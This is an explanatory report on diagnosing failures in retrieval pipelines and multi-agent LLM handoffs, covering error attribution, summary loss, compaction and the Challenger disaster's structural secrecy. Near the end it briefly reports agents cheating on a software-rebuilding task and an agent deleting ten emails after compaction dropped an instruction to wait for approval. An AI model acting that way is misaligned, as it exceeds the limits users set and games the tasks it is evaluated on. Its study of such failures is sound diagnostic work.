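Given how often each label was used, chance agreement would be about 28%, so the classifier clearly does better than chance. It is much less reliable on individual cases. When it assigned an error to the generator, the annotators agreed in only 62 of 122 cases. It identified the specific type of error with 40.3% accuracy.

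The largest disagreement is over 40 errors that the annotators attributed to retrieval and the classifier attributed to generation, partly because they followed different rules. The annotators chose the earliest stage that went wrong. The classifier attributes an error to generation if more than half of the gold chunks reached the generator, even if the retriever missed one. If a question needs three chunks, and the retriever finds two and the generator invents the rest, the error counts as retrieval under the annotators' rule and generation under the classifier's. Both attributions are consistent with what happened. Agent failures are even harder to attribute to one stage because agents' steps follow no fixed order.

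### Whether the repair uncovered errors or caused them

After the repair, errors at the first three stages fell from 560 to 246, but generation errors rose from 272 to 288. Leung and colleagues describe the generation errors as similar, since they hadn't changed the generator. Masking may explain the rise. If the retriever misses the evidence for a question, nobody finds out whether the generator would have used it properly. Once the retriever improves, some of those questions reach the generator with full evidence, and it gets some of them wrong.

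A rough calculation supports this explanation. It assumes that the generator had enough evidence for every question except those that the classifier assigned to an earlier stage. Before the repair, the generator had enough evidence for 3,108 − 560 = 2,548 questions and got 272 of them wrong, or 10.7%. After the repair, it had enough for 3,108 − 246 = 2,862 questions and got 288 wrong, or 10.1%. Its failure rate hardly changed, but it had evidence for 314 more questions. At the old rate, these would have added about 34 generation errors, and the actual increase was 16.

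The longer context may also have done some harm. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that better retrieval did not always bring better answers, and suggests that extra evidence can make the generator's task harder. The table shows some sign of this, since fabricated content rose from 34 to 53 and errors about dates from 3 to 13, although misinterpretation fell. An older study of an image-captioning pipeline, *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), lends the possibility some support. It simulated better components by paying crowdworkers to correct the output of one component at a time, and found that errors did not propagate in a simple way, so a fix at one stage need not improve the final result.

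The classifier's rule may also account for some of the rise. When more chunks reach the generator, more questions pass the halfway mark in step 2, so the classifier may have relabeled some errors even though their cause was the same.

An engineer should compare each question's labels across the two runs, because totals can't separate these explanations. A question with a retrieval error in the first run and a generation error in the second suggests masking. One that went from right to wrong suggests that the longer context made the answer worse, or that the model's output varies between runs. The engineer can also look for masked errors before repairing anything by giving the generator only the gold chunks for each of the 832 questions. Improving the earlier stages won't fix the questions the generator still gets wrong.

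### When the generator has the evidence and still fails

Gold chunks are available only in testing, because identifying them requires the correct answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a standard that works on live questions. A context is sufficient if it supports some plausible, definite answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. The five chunks in the Price case were insufficient by this standard, since they gave only one of the two sentences. A language model judging sufficiency from the question and context alone agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. Such a judge could have flagged the Price run but could not have identified the reranker as the cause.

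Joren and colleagues found that the leading models of 2024 sometimes answered wrongly even when the context was sufficient. When it was insufficient, they still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time, partly from what they had learned in training. Giving models documents also made them more likely to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. This effect may be why the Price generator didn't decline.

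To measure how much of the available evidence a pipeline turns into correct answers, Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, compares scores on the same questions under several conditions. If S₀ is the score without documents, S* the score with only the gold evidence, and S the score with whatever the pipeline supplies, then

recovered share = (S − S₀) / (S* − S₀)

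The measure makes sense only if the gold evidence helps, meaning that S* is greater than S₀. Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide suitable figures for current models in *VELD-QA*. They asked each model 1,452 questions about real PDF documents under three conditions: without the document, with the gold pages, and with the three pages that a retriever ranked highest.

| Model | No document | Gold pages | Three retrieved pages | Recovered share |
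|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4% | 81.7% | 74.9% | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6% | 70.5% | 51.7% | 0.68 |

Claude Opus 5.5 recovered more even though its retriever found fewer of the gold pages. The Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored only slightly below their results with gold pages alone when the retriever found every gold page, but fell much further behind when it missed some, so most of their loss from retrieval comes from missing pages. The older Gemini models lost a lot even with complete retrieval, and often cited the right page but took the wrong value from it.

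Even the best model failed on nearly a fifth of the questions when it had exactly the right pages. The nine models did worst on tables in financial reports, with an average accuracy of 28.9%. When Sourati and colleagues added a typed copy of the table to the same pages, GPT-5.4's accuracy on these questions rose from 27.7% to 68.5%. The original pages already contained the numbers, but in a form the model couldn't read reliably. Page-level recall would be perfect with or without the typed copy.

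Models can also fail on questions that require combining several passages, even when they have read all of them. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) reports 2,758 wrong answers out of 6,000, and for 1,510 of them the model had read every paragraph that the benchmark marks as necessary. These counts overstate the problem because the scoring also rejected correct answers with unexpected wording. Model size matters too. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), models with up to 7 billion parameters received the right passage and often wrote something unrelated to it, and a quarter of the largest model's failures were refusals. Leung and colleagues' generator was only slightly larger, so a current model would probably avoid some of the 272 generation errors.

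Researchers have long suspected that the position of evidence in a prompt can cause a model to leave it out, because older models were worse at using facts from the middle of a long prompt. Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026), in *Mixing Matters*, moved one relevant document through ten positions among nine irrelevant ones. A small transformer (the standard design for language models) was 5.2 percentage points more accurate with the document at the start than in the middle, and 7.5 points more accurate with it at the end. But in a test on 200 questions, a different prompt template cut the start's advantage from 7 points to 0.5. *LongCrafter* (2026) describes a test with the relevant document at five different positions among 20, in which accuracy at late positions ranged from about 40% to nearly perfect depending on the training data. In *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025), Gemini 2.5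 Flash found all 26 planted facts wherever they were. With five short chunks and a recent model, position is unlikely to be the cause, and shuffling the chunks and rerunning the question is a quick way to check.

A model's earlier wrong answer can also keep a retrieved fact out of its final answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) took a wrong answer that a model had given without documents, put it back into the conversation as the model's own previous reply, and then supplied passages containing the correct answer. For Nemotron, an open-weight model, a confident earlier reply lowered accuracy by 16.1 points compared with the same passages alone. An agent that writes down a guess before searching may cause itself the same problem.

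### Pages that an agent finds but doesn't open

Unlike a fixed pipeline, a search agent sees a list of titles and previews and decides which pages to open. When Pagadala and colleagues put the page with the answer at the top of the first list, agents often didn't open it. Placing the decisive passage in the prompt, instead of an irrelevant one, raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, but the exact sizes are uncertain because each model was tested on only 25 or 26 questions. Nemotron kept searching until its budget ran out, and gave no answer, in 19 of 51 runs where it already had the passage.

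*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) found the same behaviour in a commercial system. In August 2026, the researchers asked GPT-5.6 Luna, with its own web search, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It searched once, got 18 results, opened none, and confirmed the claim, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March. Across seven model configurations given identical search results, answers that relied on previews alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. On 50 claims about sport, the open-weight model gemma-4-31b accepted the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the page itself, and never when the page was in its prompt.

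For agents, the trace should separately record the pages a search listed and the pages the agent opened. If the agent doesn't open the page containing the fact, retriever recall can be 1 while context recall is 0, and a longer list of results won't help.

### Why retrieving a fact isn't enough for knowing it

The sentence about Price's eight years reached the reranker's prompt, but nothing after the reranker depended on that number. Even if the model inside the reranker had represented that eight is more than four, it could not have passed this on, because the reranker outputs only an ordering of chunks. The sentence's presence in the prompt is therefore not enough to show that the pipeline knew it and failed to mention it.

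Editing the source tests whether an answer depends on it or merely agrees with it. Suppose an engineer changes Price's sentence from eight years to two and the ranking stays the same. The generator then receives the same five chunks and should again answer "Torres", which would now be correct. The pipeline would give that answer whatever Price's sentence was, so the answer can't be based on knowledge of the sentence, even when it is correct.

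On Hiller and Randall's view, though, the answer depends on whether the pipeline's structure was working properly, and errors by stage give a rough idea of that. The classifier assigned 59 errors on the 3,108 English questions (1.9%) to the reranker, and 399 errors on 3,601 Chinese questions (11.1%) to the same reranker. One could reasonably say that the pipeline usually delivers what it retrieves from English documents and failed to do so for Price, but this would be harder to say about Chinese documents. The percentages are approximate, since the annotators agreed with only about half of the classifier's reranking labels on the English questions.

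A fact can reach the generator's internal computation and still be missing from the answer. A language model processes its input in layers, and researchers can estimate how it ranks possible answers at each one. Walters and colleagues did this with questions about footballers who had changed clubs. The prompt contained both a false statement that the player was still at the old club and a current page naming the new one. In the cases that qwen3-8b got wrong, the new club ranked above the old one at the start of the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the final layers. In gemma-4-31b's failures, the old club stayed ahead throughout. These estimates don't establish what caused the reversal in qwen3-8b. Even a complete trace of prompts and outputs would not show that reversal, and the run's context recall would be 1.

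## Measuring what is lost when one agent hands work to another

The reranker in the Price pipeline passed on whole chunks, so each fact either arrived intact or did not arrive, and comparing two lists of chunks was enough to find the missing one. Agents mostly hand over text they have written, such as a report to an orchestrator or a note to a successor. That text can omit a fact, state it vaguely or get it wrong, and comparing lists of chunks will not show which of these happened.

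### What a summary can carry

Let Y be the right answer, H the full record that an agent worked from, and M the summary it wrote from that record alone. Then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; H)

where I is again mutual information. The summary can't reveal more about the answer than the record does, because anyone with the record could write the same summary and then do whatever its reader would do. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) uses this rule, the data processing inequality, to argue that one agent with the whole context should do at least as well as a team that exchanges summaries.

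The loss in a handoff is what the record would still add for someone who has already read the summary:

loss = I(Y; H | M) = I(Y; H) − I(Y; M)

In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) credit this formula to *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026). The formula for agents that report probabilities, introduced earlier with the connector example, measures the same quantity, with the agents' reports as the summary.

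How much a handoff loses depends on the question. Suppose a subagent reads two court judgments and reports only that Price got the longer sentence. The handoff has lost nothing if the user wants to know who got the longer sentence, but the report is nearly useless if the user wants to know how much longer it was. A subagent that doesn't know the next question has to guess what to keep, or send everything.

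Chu and Shen measured this loss with a lookup task in which one agent held a table of yes-or-no entries and another knew which entry mattered. With 1,024 entries, a table holder that doesn't know which one is needed must send about 1,024 bits to be sure of including it. If the other agent asks first, the request takes ten bits and the reply takes one. In tests with smaller tables and a limit of 64 tokens, two Qwen models got all 100 answers right when the request came first, and 74 when the table holder had to send entries without knowing the request. Writing the table more compactly removed the difference.

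The inequality describes what the best possible reader could do. *PACE* (2026) gives two conditions under which the inequality favours a single agent: both sides spend the same number of reasoning tokens, and the single agent reasons as well over a long context as over a short one. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a message can also contain everything its reader needs in a form the reader can't use.

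Ao and colleagues split a planner's risk of a wrong decision into two parts, V + e. V is the risk that even a perfect planner would face with the information available, and e is the extra risk from using that information badly. Thinking harder about a report can reduce e, but only new information, such as from a second look at the record, can reduce V.

One example is a service centre with staff for eleven of twelve appointments. Each appointment has a record that may list an outside provider. A specialist can report whether one particular provider is available, or whether any provider is. A yes to the first question completes the plan, while after a yes to the second the planner knows which record to open but still has to find the provider's name there. Both reports are one word long and accurate, so neither length nor accuracy measures how much work a report leaves for its reader.

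### The handoff tax

A summary has one advantage that the inequality ignores, which is that it is short. Models tend to make more mistakes as their context fills, so a fresh agent with a brief note may do better than one that carries the whole history. Anchan and Sen weigh the two effects against each other. They write ε(c) for the chance that a step fails when the context holds c tokens, and define the loss on that step as

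g(c) = −log(1 − ε(c))

Success probabilities multiply from step to step, but losses in this form add up. The handoff tax is then

h = G(M) − G(H) + Σ [g(long) − g(short)]

G(M) is the loss on a stretch of work that starts from the summary, and G(H) is the loss on the same stretch when it starts from the full record. The sum runs over the steps in the stretch, where "long" is the context size with the record and "short" is the size with the summary. The sum removes the benefit of a short context, so h measures only the loss caused by the missing information.

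Anchan and Sen had gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, keep a running balance through a ledger. Some entries referred to earlier ones only by number, so the agent needed the history. It failed on 2.7% of steps when its context was under 2,000 tokens and on 71% when it was above 36,000. After twelve transactions, the researchers ran the next five twice, once with the agent continuing from its history and once with a fresh agent starting from a note of about 180 tokens. The continuing agent failed on 5.2% of the graded steps and the fresh agent on 2.0%.

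The note appears to do better than the record only because it is shorter. After correcting for context size, the estimated handoff tax was 0.036 (95% interval −0.10 to 0.18), including the effect of occasional notes that got the balance wrong. This means each handoff cut the chance of finishing correctly by about 3.5%, though the estimate is rough.

If g rises in a straight line with slope λ, each step adds k tokens, a summary takes s tokens and each agent does one step, then splitting a task of L steps pays when

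L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

With illustrative values of h = 0.02, λ = 0.000005, k = 400 and s = 300, the right-hand side is 21.5, so splitting helps when a task has at least 22 steps. Handing off after every step is wasteful, though. On long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h / (λk)), or 4.5 with these values. If a model is equally accurate at every context size, splitting never helps.

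From the measured curve and tax, Anchan and Sen predicted that splitting the ledger among agents with five transactions each would start to help at a length of ten. They then tested lengths of 20, 50 and 100, where the split system got the final balance right on 64%, 18% and 10% of ledgers, and the single agent on 49%, 4% and 0%. They tested nothing shorter than ten, so they never observed the single agent outperforming the split system. A model that handles long contexts better would need a longer ledger before splitting helped.

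### Fifty-six worlds with hidden rules

On real tasks, an observer can't easily tell what the writer of a note knew. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, avoided this problem by building tasks whose content was known in advance. Each of the 56 "worlds" is a small text program with hidden rules. One has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate the right settings for the dials. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it only if the dials are set correctly and the agent has made one other move in between.

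An agent plays a "life" until it runs out of moves, breaks a rule that ends the life, or reaches the goal, and scores 0 to 5 marks. Successive lives share the same rules but have different layouts, so memorising a route doesn't help. Each world's rules fit in a 300-character note. A reference model reached the goal in 95.8% of lives when given such a note from the designer, and in 0.6% without one.

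Liu compared six conditions, four of which are sequences of eight lives. The table gives the marks for GPT-6.1 Sol, averaged over lives five to eight for the sequences. The last column covers the ten worlds where this model lost the most marks by handing over.

| Condition | What the agent receives | What the writer of the note reads | 56 worlds | Ten worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | Nothing | No note | 1.96 | No figure |
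| Relay | A 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 3.77 | 1.65 |
| Compaction relay | A 300-character note | The previous note and the record of every life so far | 4.16 | 3.47 |
| Record relay | The full record of earlier lives | No note | No figure | 4.29 |
| Memory | Everything, since one agent plays all eight lives | No note | 4.41 | 4.24 |
| Oracle | The designer's note | No note | 4.96 | No figure |

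The share of learning that doesn't get through the notes is

(Memory − Relay) / (Memory − Solo)

which is 0.64 / 2.45, or 26%, for GPT-6.1 Sol. Across the six models it ranged from 19% for GPT-6 Astra to 48% for GPT-5.6 Luna. For four of the models, a chain of eight agents ended up where a single agent stood after about four lives, and the other two did worse.

The table also shows where the loss arises. On the ten worlds, Memory beats Relay by 2.59 marks. Fresh agents with the full record did as well as the original agent, so the loss doesn't come from replacing the agent. Compressing the record once into 300 characters lowers the score by 0.82 marks. Writing each note from the previous note instead of from the record lowers it by another 1.82 marks, or 70% of the loss. Writing from the record recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra.

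Those percentages probably overstate the remedy's effect. Liu chose the ten worlds because Relay had done badly there compared with Memory. Some of that gap will have been bad luck, so a new condition would seem to close part of it even if it had no effect. The result for GPT-6.1 Sol avoids this problem because it covers all 56 worlds. Writing from the record recovered 0.39 marks (interval 0.15 to 0.64) of the 0.64 lost, or 61%.

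The loss was largest on worlds that a model could only just learn. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.03 marks on worlds that its Memory agent solved within two lives, and 1.01 on those it solved after the fourth life or never. If one life reveals the rule, the note only has to state it, but if the rule takes several lives to see, no writer in the chain has enough observations to work it out or to judge which ones the next writer will need.

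The records of several lives together can give distributed knowledge, in the logician's sense, of a rule that cannot be worked out from any one life. In the evacuation task, the agents failed to pool their facts, but the facts still existed and software could paste them in. A relay chain discards the record of each life after one reading, so a rule that could once be recovered may be permanently lost.

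### Never understood, or understood and not passed on

A fact can be missing from a note because the writer never worked it out or because the writer knew it and left it out. More reading can help only in the first case, and better instructions for writing notes only in the second.

Liu graded the notes by having a separate model use them to answer multiple-choice questions about the rules, with one option for when the note didn't contain the answer. This classified each fact as right, wrong or absent. In the chains of GPT-6.1 Sol, a fact that was right in one note was still right in the next 89% of the time, but an absent fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time.

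A missing fact alone doesn't show which explanation holds, but the other conditions suggest that the writers hadn't found the rules. With the same limit of 300 characters, the same model stated 47% of the facts when it could read all the lives and 24% when it couldn't. Asking it to record its evidence, revise the old note or keep a ledger of confirmed and open points made little difference. Notes of 1,500 characters raised the score on the ten worlds from 1.65 to 3.83, but the extra length didn't help a writer with the full record. Liu thinks the longer notes helped because they had room for raw observations, which later agents could interpret.

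Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *AppSci-Bench*, found cases where the writer did have the information. Their benchmark asks a model to build an AI agent for a simulated business customer. In one setup, an orchestrator interviews the customer and delegates the coding to a subagent, which sees only the orchestrator's written instructions. The researchers checked 292 builds for exact field names, which either appear in a message or don't, and sorted the failures into three kinds:

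- handoff loss, when the orchestrator had the name but put it in no message to the subagent;
- elicitation gap, when the orchestrator never obtained the name;
- implementation error, when the subagent received the name and still got it wrong.

Handoff loss affected 29 of the 292 builds, or 9.9%. In all 29, the handoff dropped "file_data", the name of the field that holds an attached file. In one build, the orchestrator told the subagent that the document's text was whatever came in the input. The subagent wrote code that looked for fields called "content", "data" and "b64", so the finished agent, which was meant to review contracts, never received them. Another 25 failures concerned the fields of the reply. Of these, 19 were elicitation gaps (agents that fail to ask, as in the hidden-profile tests) and six were implementation errors.

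The 9.9% is a minimum, because the check covers only exact names and not business rules or customer preferences. Losses also varied widely by model and task. On the tasks with attachments, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the field in 18 builds each, while GPT-OSS-120B lost it in eight. Of the 29 losses, 24 were in the contract-review task, whose specification had no section on the interface. Srivastava and colleagues found no such failures in the three models they tested when a single coding agent read the interface file and wrote the code itself.

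An engineer can make the same distinction in other pipelines by checking a missing fact in three ways. They can ask the writer about it in a copy of the run, so that the question doesn't influence the note. They can also ask a fresh model that has only the note, and look at what the successor did.

| Writer knows the fact | Reader of the note knows it | Successor uses it | Diagnosis | Likely repair |
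|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Never understood or never obtained | Show the writer more of the record, or have it ask |
| Yes | No | No | Understood and not passed on | Copy the item word for word, or allow a longer note |
| Yes | Yes | No | Passed on and not used | Change the successor's prompt or model |

The questions should not contain the answer, since a model that failed to work out a rule may still recognise it. If the trace clearly shows whether the writer had a fact, such as a field name in its prompt, searching the trace is more reliable than asking the writer.

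### Summaries inside one long run

An agent can also hand work to itself through compaction. When a long run fills the context window, the software prompts the model to summarise its work, discards the rest and continues from the summary.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested compaction on long tasks such as reproducing research papers and rebuilding software. Compacting at 160,000 tokens rather than 380,000 made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which can take in about a million tokens. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on the research papers when compaction came early. Salle and colleagues say compaction generally did no damage because the agents' work was in files, which they could read again.

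The software task forbade copying the original program, using the internet and submitting anything but an original implementation. No file contained these three rules. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of them, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the prompt asked for constraints to be kept. As in Liu's chains, each summary was based on the one before, and nothing restored a rule once it was gone. The average number of missing rules per summary ranged from 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The cheating began before the first compaction, so the missing rules didn't start it.

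In 44 real coding sessions, 81% of users' constraints survived the next compaction. Summaries dropped about 6% of the requirements for what to build, but about 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. Such omissions can do harm. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent deleted ten emails after its summary dropped an instruction to wait for approval.

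Salle and colleagues also saved the full history to a file before each compaction, but this did not raise scores. Liu put the record into the writer's input, whereas Salle and colleagues left it on disk with a pointer in the summary, for the agent to open if it chose to. This difference may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Search agents often fail to open the decisive page, and these agents may not have opened the saved history. It may also have added little, since the agents' own files already held most of what they needed.

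Compaction can also improve results, as one would expect from the handoff tax. In *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), a developer's test of its own product, compaction raised a 27-billion-parameter model's success rate on long coding tasks by 12.3 percentage points. The gain disappeared when the agent had little time.

### Taking over interrupted work

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted coding agents partway through 75 software repairs and had a second agent continue. The successor received the task and the half-changed code, either alone or with the first agent's full trace, a free-form summary, or a structured note with fixed fields. Handoff debt is the extra work a successor does because the handoff gave it too little information. The table gives results for two open-weight successors over 181 interruptions. An event is one model action or one tool result.

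| Handoff | Qwen: solved | Qwen: median events | Devstral: solved | Devstral: median events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 46.4% | 99 | 34.3% | 175 |
| Full trace | 52.5% | 41 | 49.2% | 73 |
| Free summary | 51.4% | 53 | 43.6% | 123 |
| Structured note | 50.8% | 55 | 44.8% | 125 |

Across three successor models, extra information cut the median number of events by 20% to 59% and the tokens processed by 42% to 63%. The gains in solved tasks were smaller, and for notes they were statistically significant only with Devstral. Since the successors still had the code and could rerun the tests, they could rediscover most of what a note left out. A poor handoff mainly wastes effort in that situation, but it lowered scores in Liu's worlds, where the earlier lives were gone.

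The full trace did best, but it made the successor's first prompt about 87,000 characters long, compared with about 10,000 for either kind of note. KC and Budathoki found the largest debt when the interruption came after a failed test and a first attempt to fix it. The code shows what the first agent changed but not what it had tested or why it changed course.

### Writing a handoff

The best-supported advice is to write each summary from the original record rather than from the last summary. Liu showed this by changing only what the writer could read. But the worlds in these experiments were tiny, and the record of a long coding run may not fit into any context window, which is why the run needed compaction. The writer would then have to search the record or read it in parts, and the experiments don't show how well that works. Where using the original record isn't practical, a longer note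 that includes raw observations is the next best choice.

Information that must arrive exactly should be copied, not paraphrased. Srivastava and colleagues plan to pass their interface specification to the subagent as a file. The user's standing instructions should also be copied, and software can attach them unchanged after every compaction using a few tokens. In Salle and colleagues' tests, asking the model to remember the instructions was not enough.

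A successor also needs to be able to consult the record, and the service-centre example suggests that the note should say which part to open and what to look for. The note should give priority to anything the successor can't find for itself, such as which tests failed and which explanations the writer has ruled out. KC and Budathoki told successors to treat the note as evidence to check, which is sensible because compressed notes slightly lowered one model's success on unfinished tasks.

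Neither Liu nor KC and Budathoki found that a fixed format beat free prose. A more modest use of fixed fields is to let a program refuse to send a handoff while any field is empty.

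## Checking whether the organisation of the pipeline hides warnings

A handoff with every field filled in can still mislead, even if nobody lies, for instance when the writer lists a serious problem as a minor one. A well-documented case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built its booster rockets, had argued against launching. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, later asked four senior officials whether they had known about the objection, and all four said they had not.

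### Structural secrecy

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that hardly anyone involved in the Challenger accident had hidden anything on purpose. She used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure and routines keep people from knowing, or from understanding, what others in it know.

Specialisation helps hide warnings because people in one unit rarely see the work of another and often couldn't judge it if they did. Sending them more paperwork may only mean they read less of it. Reporting rules can hide warnings too. NASA required managers to pass critical problems upward, but the managers closest to a problem decided whether it was critical. Reviews then condensed the evidence, because the final one covered the entire shuttle and left little time for any one part.

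The signals were also hard to interpret. Vaughan calls them mixed when flights without damage came between flights with damage, weak when the cause seemed unlikely to recur, and routine when they were so frequent that they stopped standing out.

### The O-ring evidence, from 1977 to the eve of the launch

NASA reviewed each flight at four levels. Contractors certified their own parts at Level IV. Level III consisted of project managers such as Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at the Marshall Space Flight Center. Arnold Aldrich managed the whole shuttle programme at Level II, and Jesse Moore chaired the final review at Level I.

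Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and every joint had two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, to keep the burning gas in. In 1977 a test showed that pressure opened the joint instead of closing it. A Marshall engineer called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". Marshall's rocket motor branch sent objections to its chief engineer in 1978 and 1979, but the Commission found no reply.

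In 1980 NASA labelled the joint 1R, meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup. By the end of 1982, tests had convinced Marshall that the backup might not work, so Marshall changed the label to 1. Several documents at Marshall and Thiokol still listed the joint as 1R long afterwards.

On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring. It was the worst such damage anyone ever found in a joint between booster segments, but Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system, and nobody reported it at the next top-level review. When such damage recurred in 1984, Thiokol calculated that the gas could remove at most 0.090 inches and cited a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. Marshall recorded that no remedy was necessary.

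Aldrich later searched the readiness reviews for what his office had received. One from 1984 gave figures, one from early 1985 only referred back to it, and later ones recorded only that there had been another instance and that it was not a concern. Each review relied on an earlier one, as in the relay chains where each agent wrote its note from the last one. Mulloy's project also did not class erosion as an anomaly, so nobody logged it in the system that would have carried it from flight to flight. The Commission's table lists heat, erosion or escaping gas at the O-rings on eight of the nine flights of 1985.

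In July 1985 Marshall imposed a launch constraint because of O-ring damage, and Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers. In August, NASA headquarters held a briefing on the seals without including Aldrich's office. The paperwork certifying Challenger as ready to fly was several inches thick and did not mention O-rings.

On 27 January, the temperature forecast for the next morning was far lower than at any previous launch. The table shows what happened to the engineers' warning from that evening on.

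| Time | Who received the information | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| 8:45 p.m. | Managers and engineers from Marshall, by teleconference | Thiokol advises against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight |
| 11:00 p.m. | The same people | Cold is a concern, but the data are inconclusive, and Thiokol recommends launching |
| About 11:30 p.m. | Aldrich, Level II | Rough seas may delay recovery of the boosters; nothing about O-rings |
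| 5:00 a.m. | The director of Marshall, who was outside the chain of decision | Some people at Thiokol had a concern, and the matter is resolved |
| Before launch | Moore, Level I, and the launch director | Nothing about the objection |

Between the first two rows, Thiokol muted its line for half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. Four managers then made the decision, after the most senior of them told the vice president for engineering to put on his "management hat". When the line reopened, Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone had further comments. Nobody spoke, and the people at the other sites could not have known what had happened during the break.

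### Where Vaughan and the Commission disagree

In both accounts, the warning did not reach the top. The Commission criticised Marshall's managers for what it saw as a tendency to contain serious problems and solve them internally. It said that waiving the constraints seemed to have come at the expense of safety, and that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice to accommodate a major customer.

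In Vaughan's account, the managers were following the rules, and a waiver was a normal procedure for accepting a known risk. She rejected the popular story that they knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule, according to Psych Safety's summary of *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Engineers had also helped to accept the erosion at successive reviews, so on the evening before the launch they were arguing against their own earlier conclusions. Boisjoly had no figures for the effect of cold and could only say that it was "away from goodness".

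The testimony partly supports both accounts. Reinartz's deputy urged him to alert Aldrich, and Reinartz confirmed that he himself decided not to. Someone else might have chosen differently. But Mulloy told the Commission that the O-rings were a Level III issue because no launch rule covered the temperature of the joints. The reporting rule depended on the judgement of people who already believed the risk was acceptable, so they could follow it in good faith and still tell Aldrich nothing.

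The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 makes Vaughan's explanation more plausible. Managers had come to accept foam striking the wing, as their predecessors had accepted eroded O-rings. However, *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the official Columbia report that makes this comparison, so the chapter is not independent support for her theory.

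### Secrecy, structural secrecy and normalised deviance

In structural secrecy, the information exists and nobody is hiding it, but it doesn't reach the person who needs it in a form they can use. In normalised deviance, Vaughan's best-known term, people have the information but gradually come to treat a departure from what they once required as normal. For example, NASA and Thiokol had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings at all, but within a few years they were calculating how much of a ring could burn away.

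One way to tell the last two apart is to show the original evidence to whoever made the decision. If the decision changes, the problem was structural secrecy, and if it stays the same, the person has probably come to regard the danger as normal. The launch director said he would not have launched below 53 degrees had he known of the limit, which points to structural secrecy, though he said it in hindsight. Mulloy, by contrast, had seen Thiokol's charts and still considered the risk acceptable.

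Sending more information upward helps when the problem is structural secrecy, but does little when the reader has learned to discount that information.

### How courts treat knowledge scattered over a company's staff

A company could benefit from structural secrecy if the law counted only what individual employees knew. Under the usual American rule, a company is responsible for what its employees do and know at work, but a prosecutor has to find one employee who had the whole guilty state of mind. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a court instead adds together what different employees know.

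The leading case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer handed a teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until a grand jury sent it a subpoena. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, and others knew the other parts, "the bank knows them all". The bank objected that a jury could then convict it for having a poor communications network. The appeal court upheld the instruction, reasoning that it was necessary because large companies divide up knowledge.

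The case is a weaker precedent than it sounds. The judge also required the jury to find willfulness, either in one employee or in the bank's "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. According to one witness, a head teller knew that the withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately didn't file a report because the man was "a good customer". Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, therefore doubt that the conviction depended on combining what different employees knew.

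Other courts have been wary of the doctrine. In 2010 a federal appeal court in Washington refused to let plaintiffs in a civil fraud case prove a company's guilty state of mind by combining pieces of innocent knowledge. Legal scholars object that the doctrine punishes negligence as if it were knowledge. In 2025 officials at the US Justice Department said they did not want to hold companies liable for knowledge scattered across the company, though they left room for exceptions. But Nyquist and colleagues add that courts are reluctant to protect a company that deliberately divided up its information.

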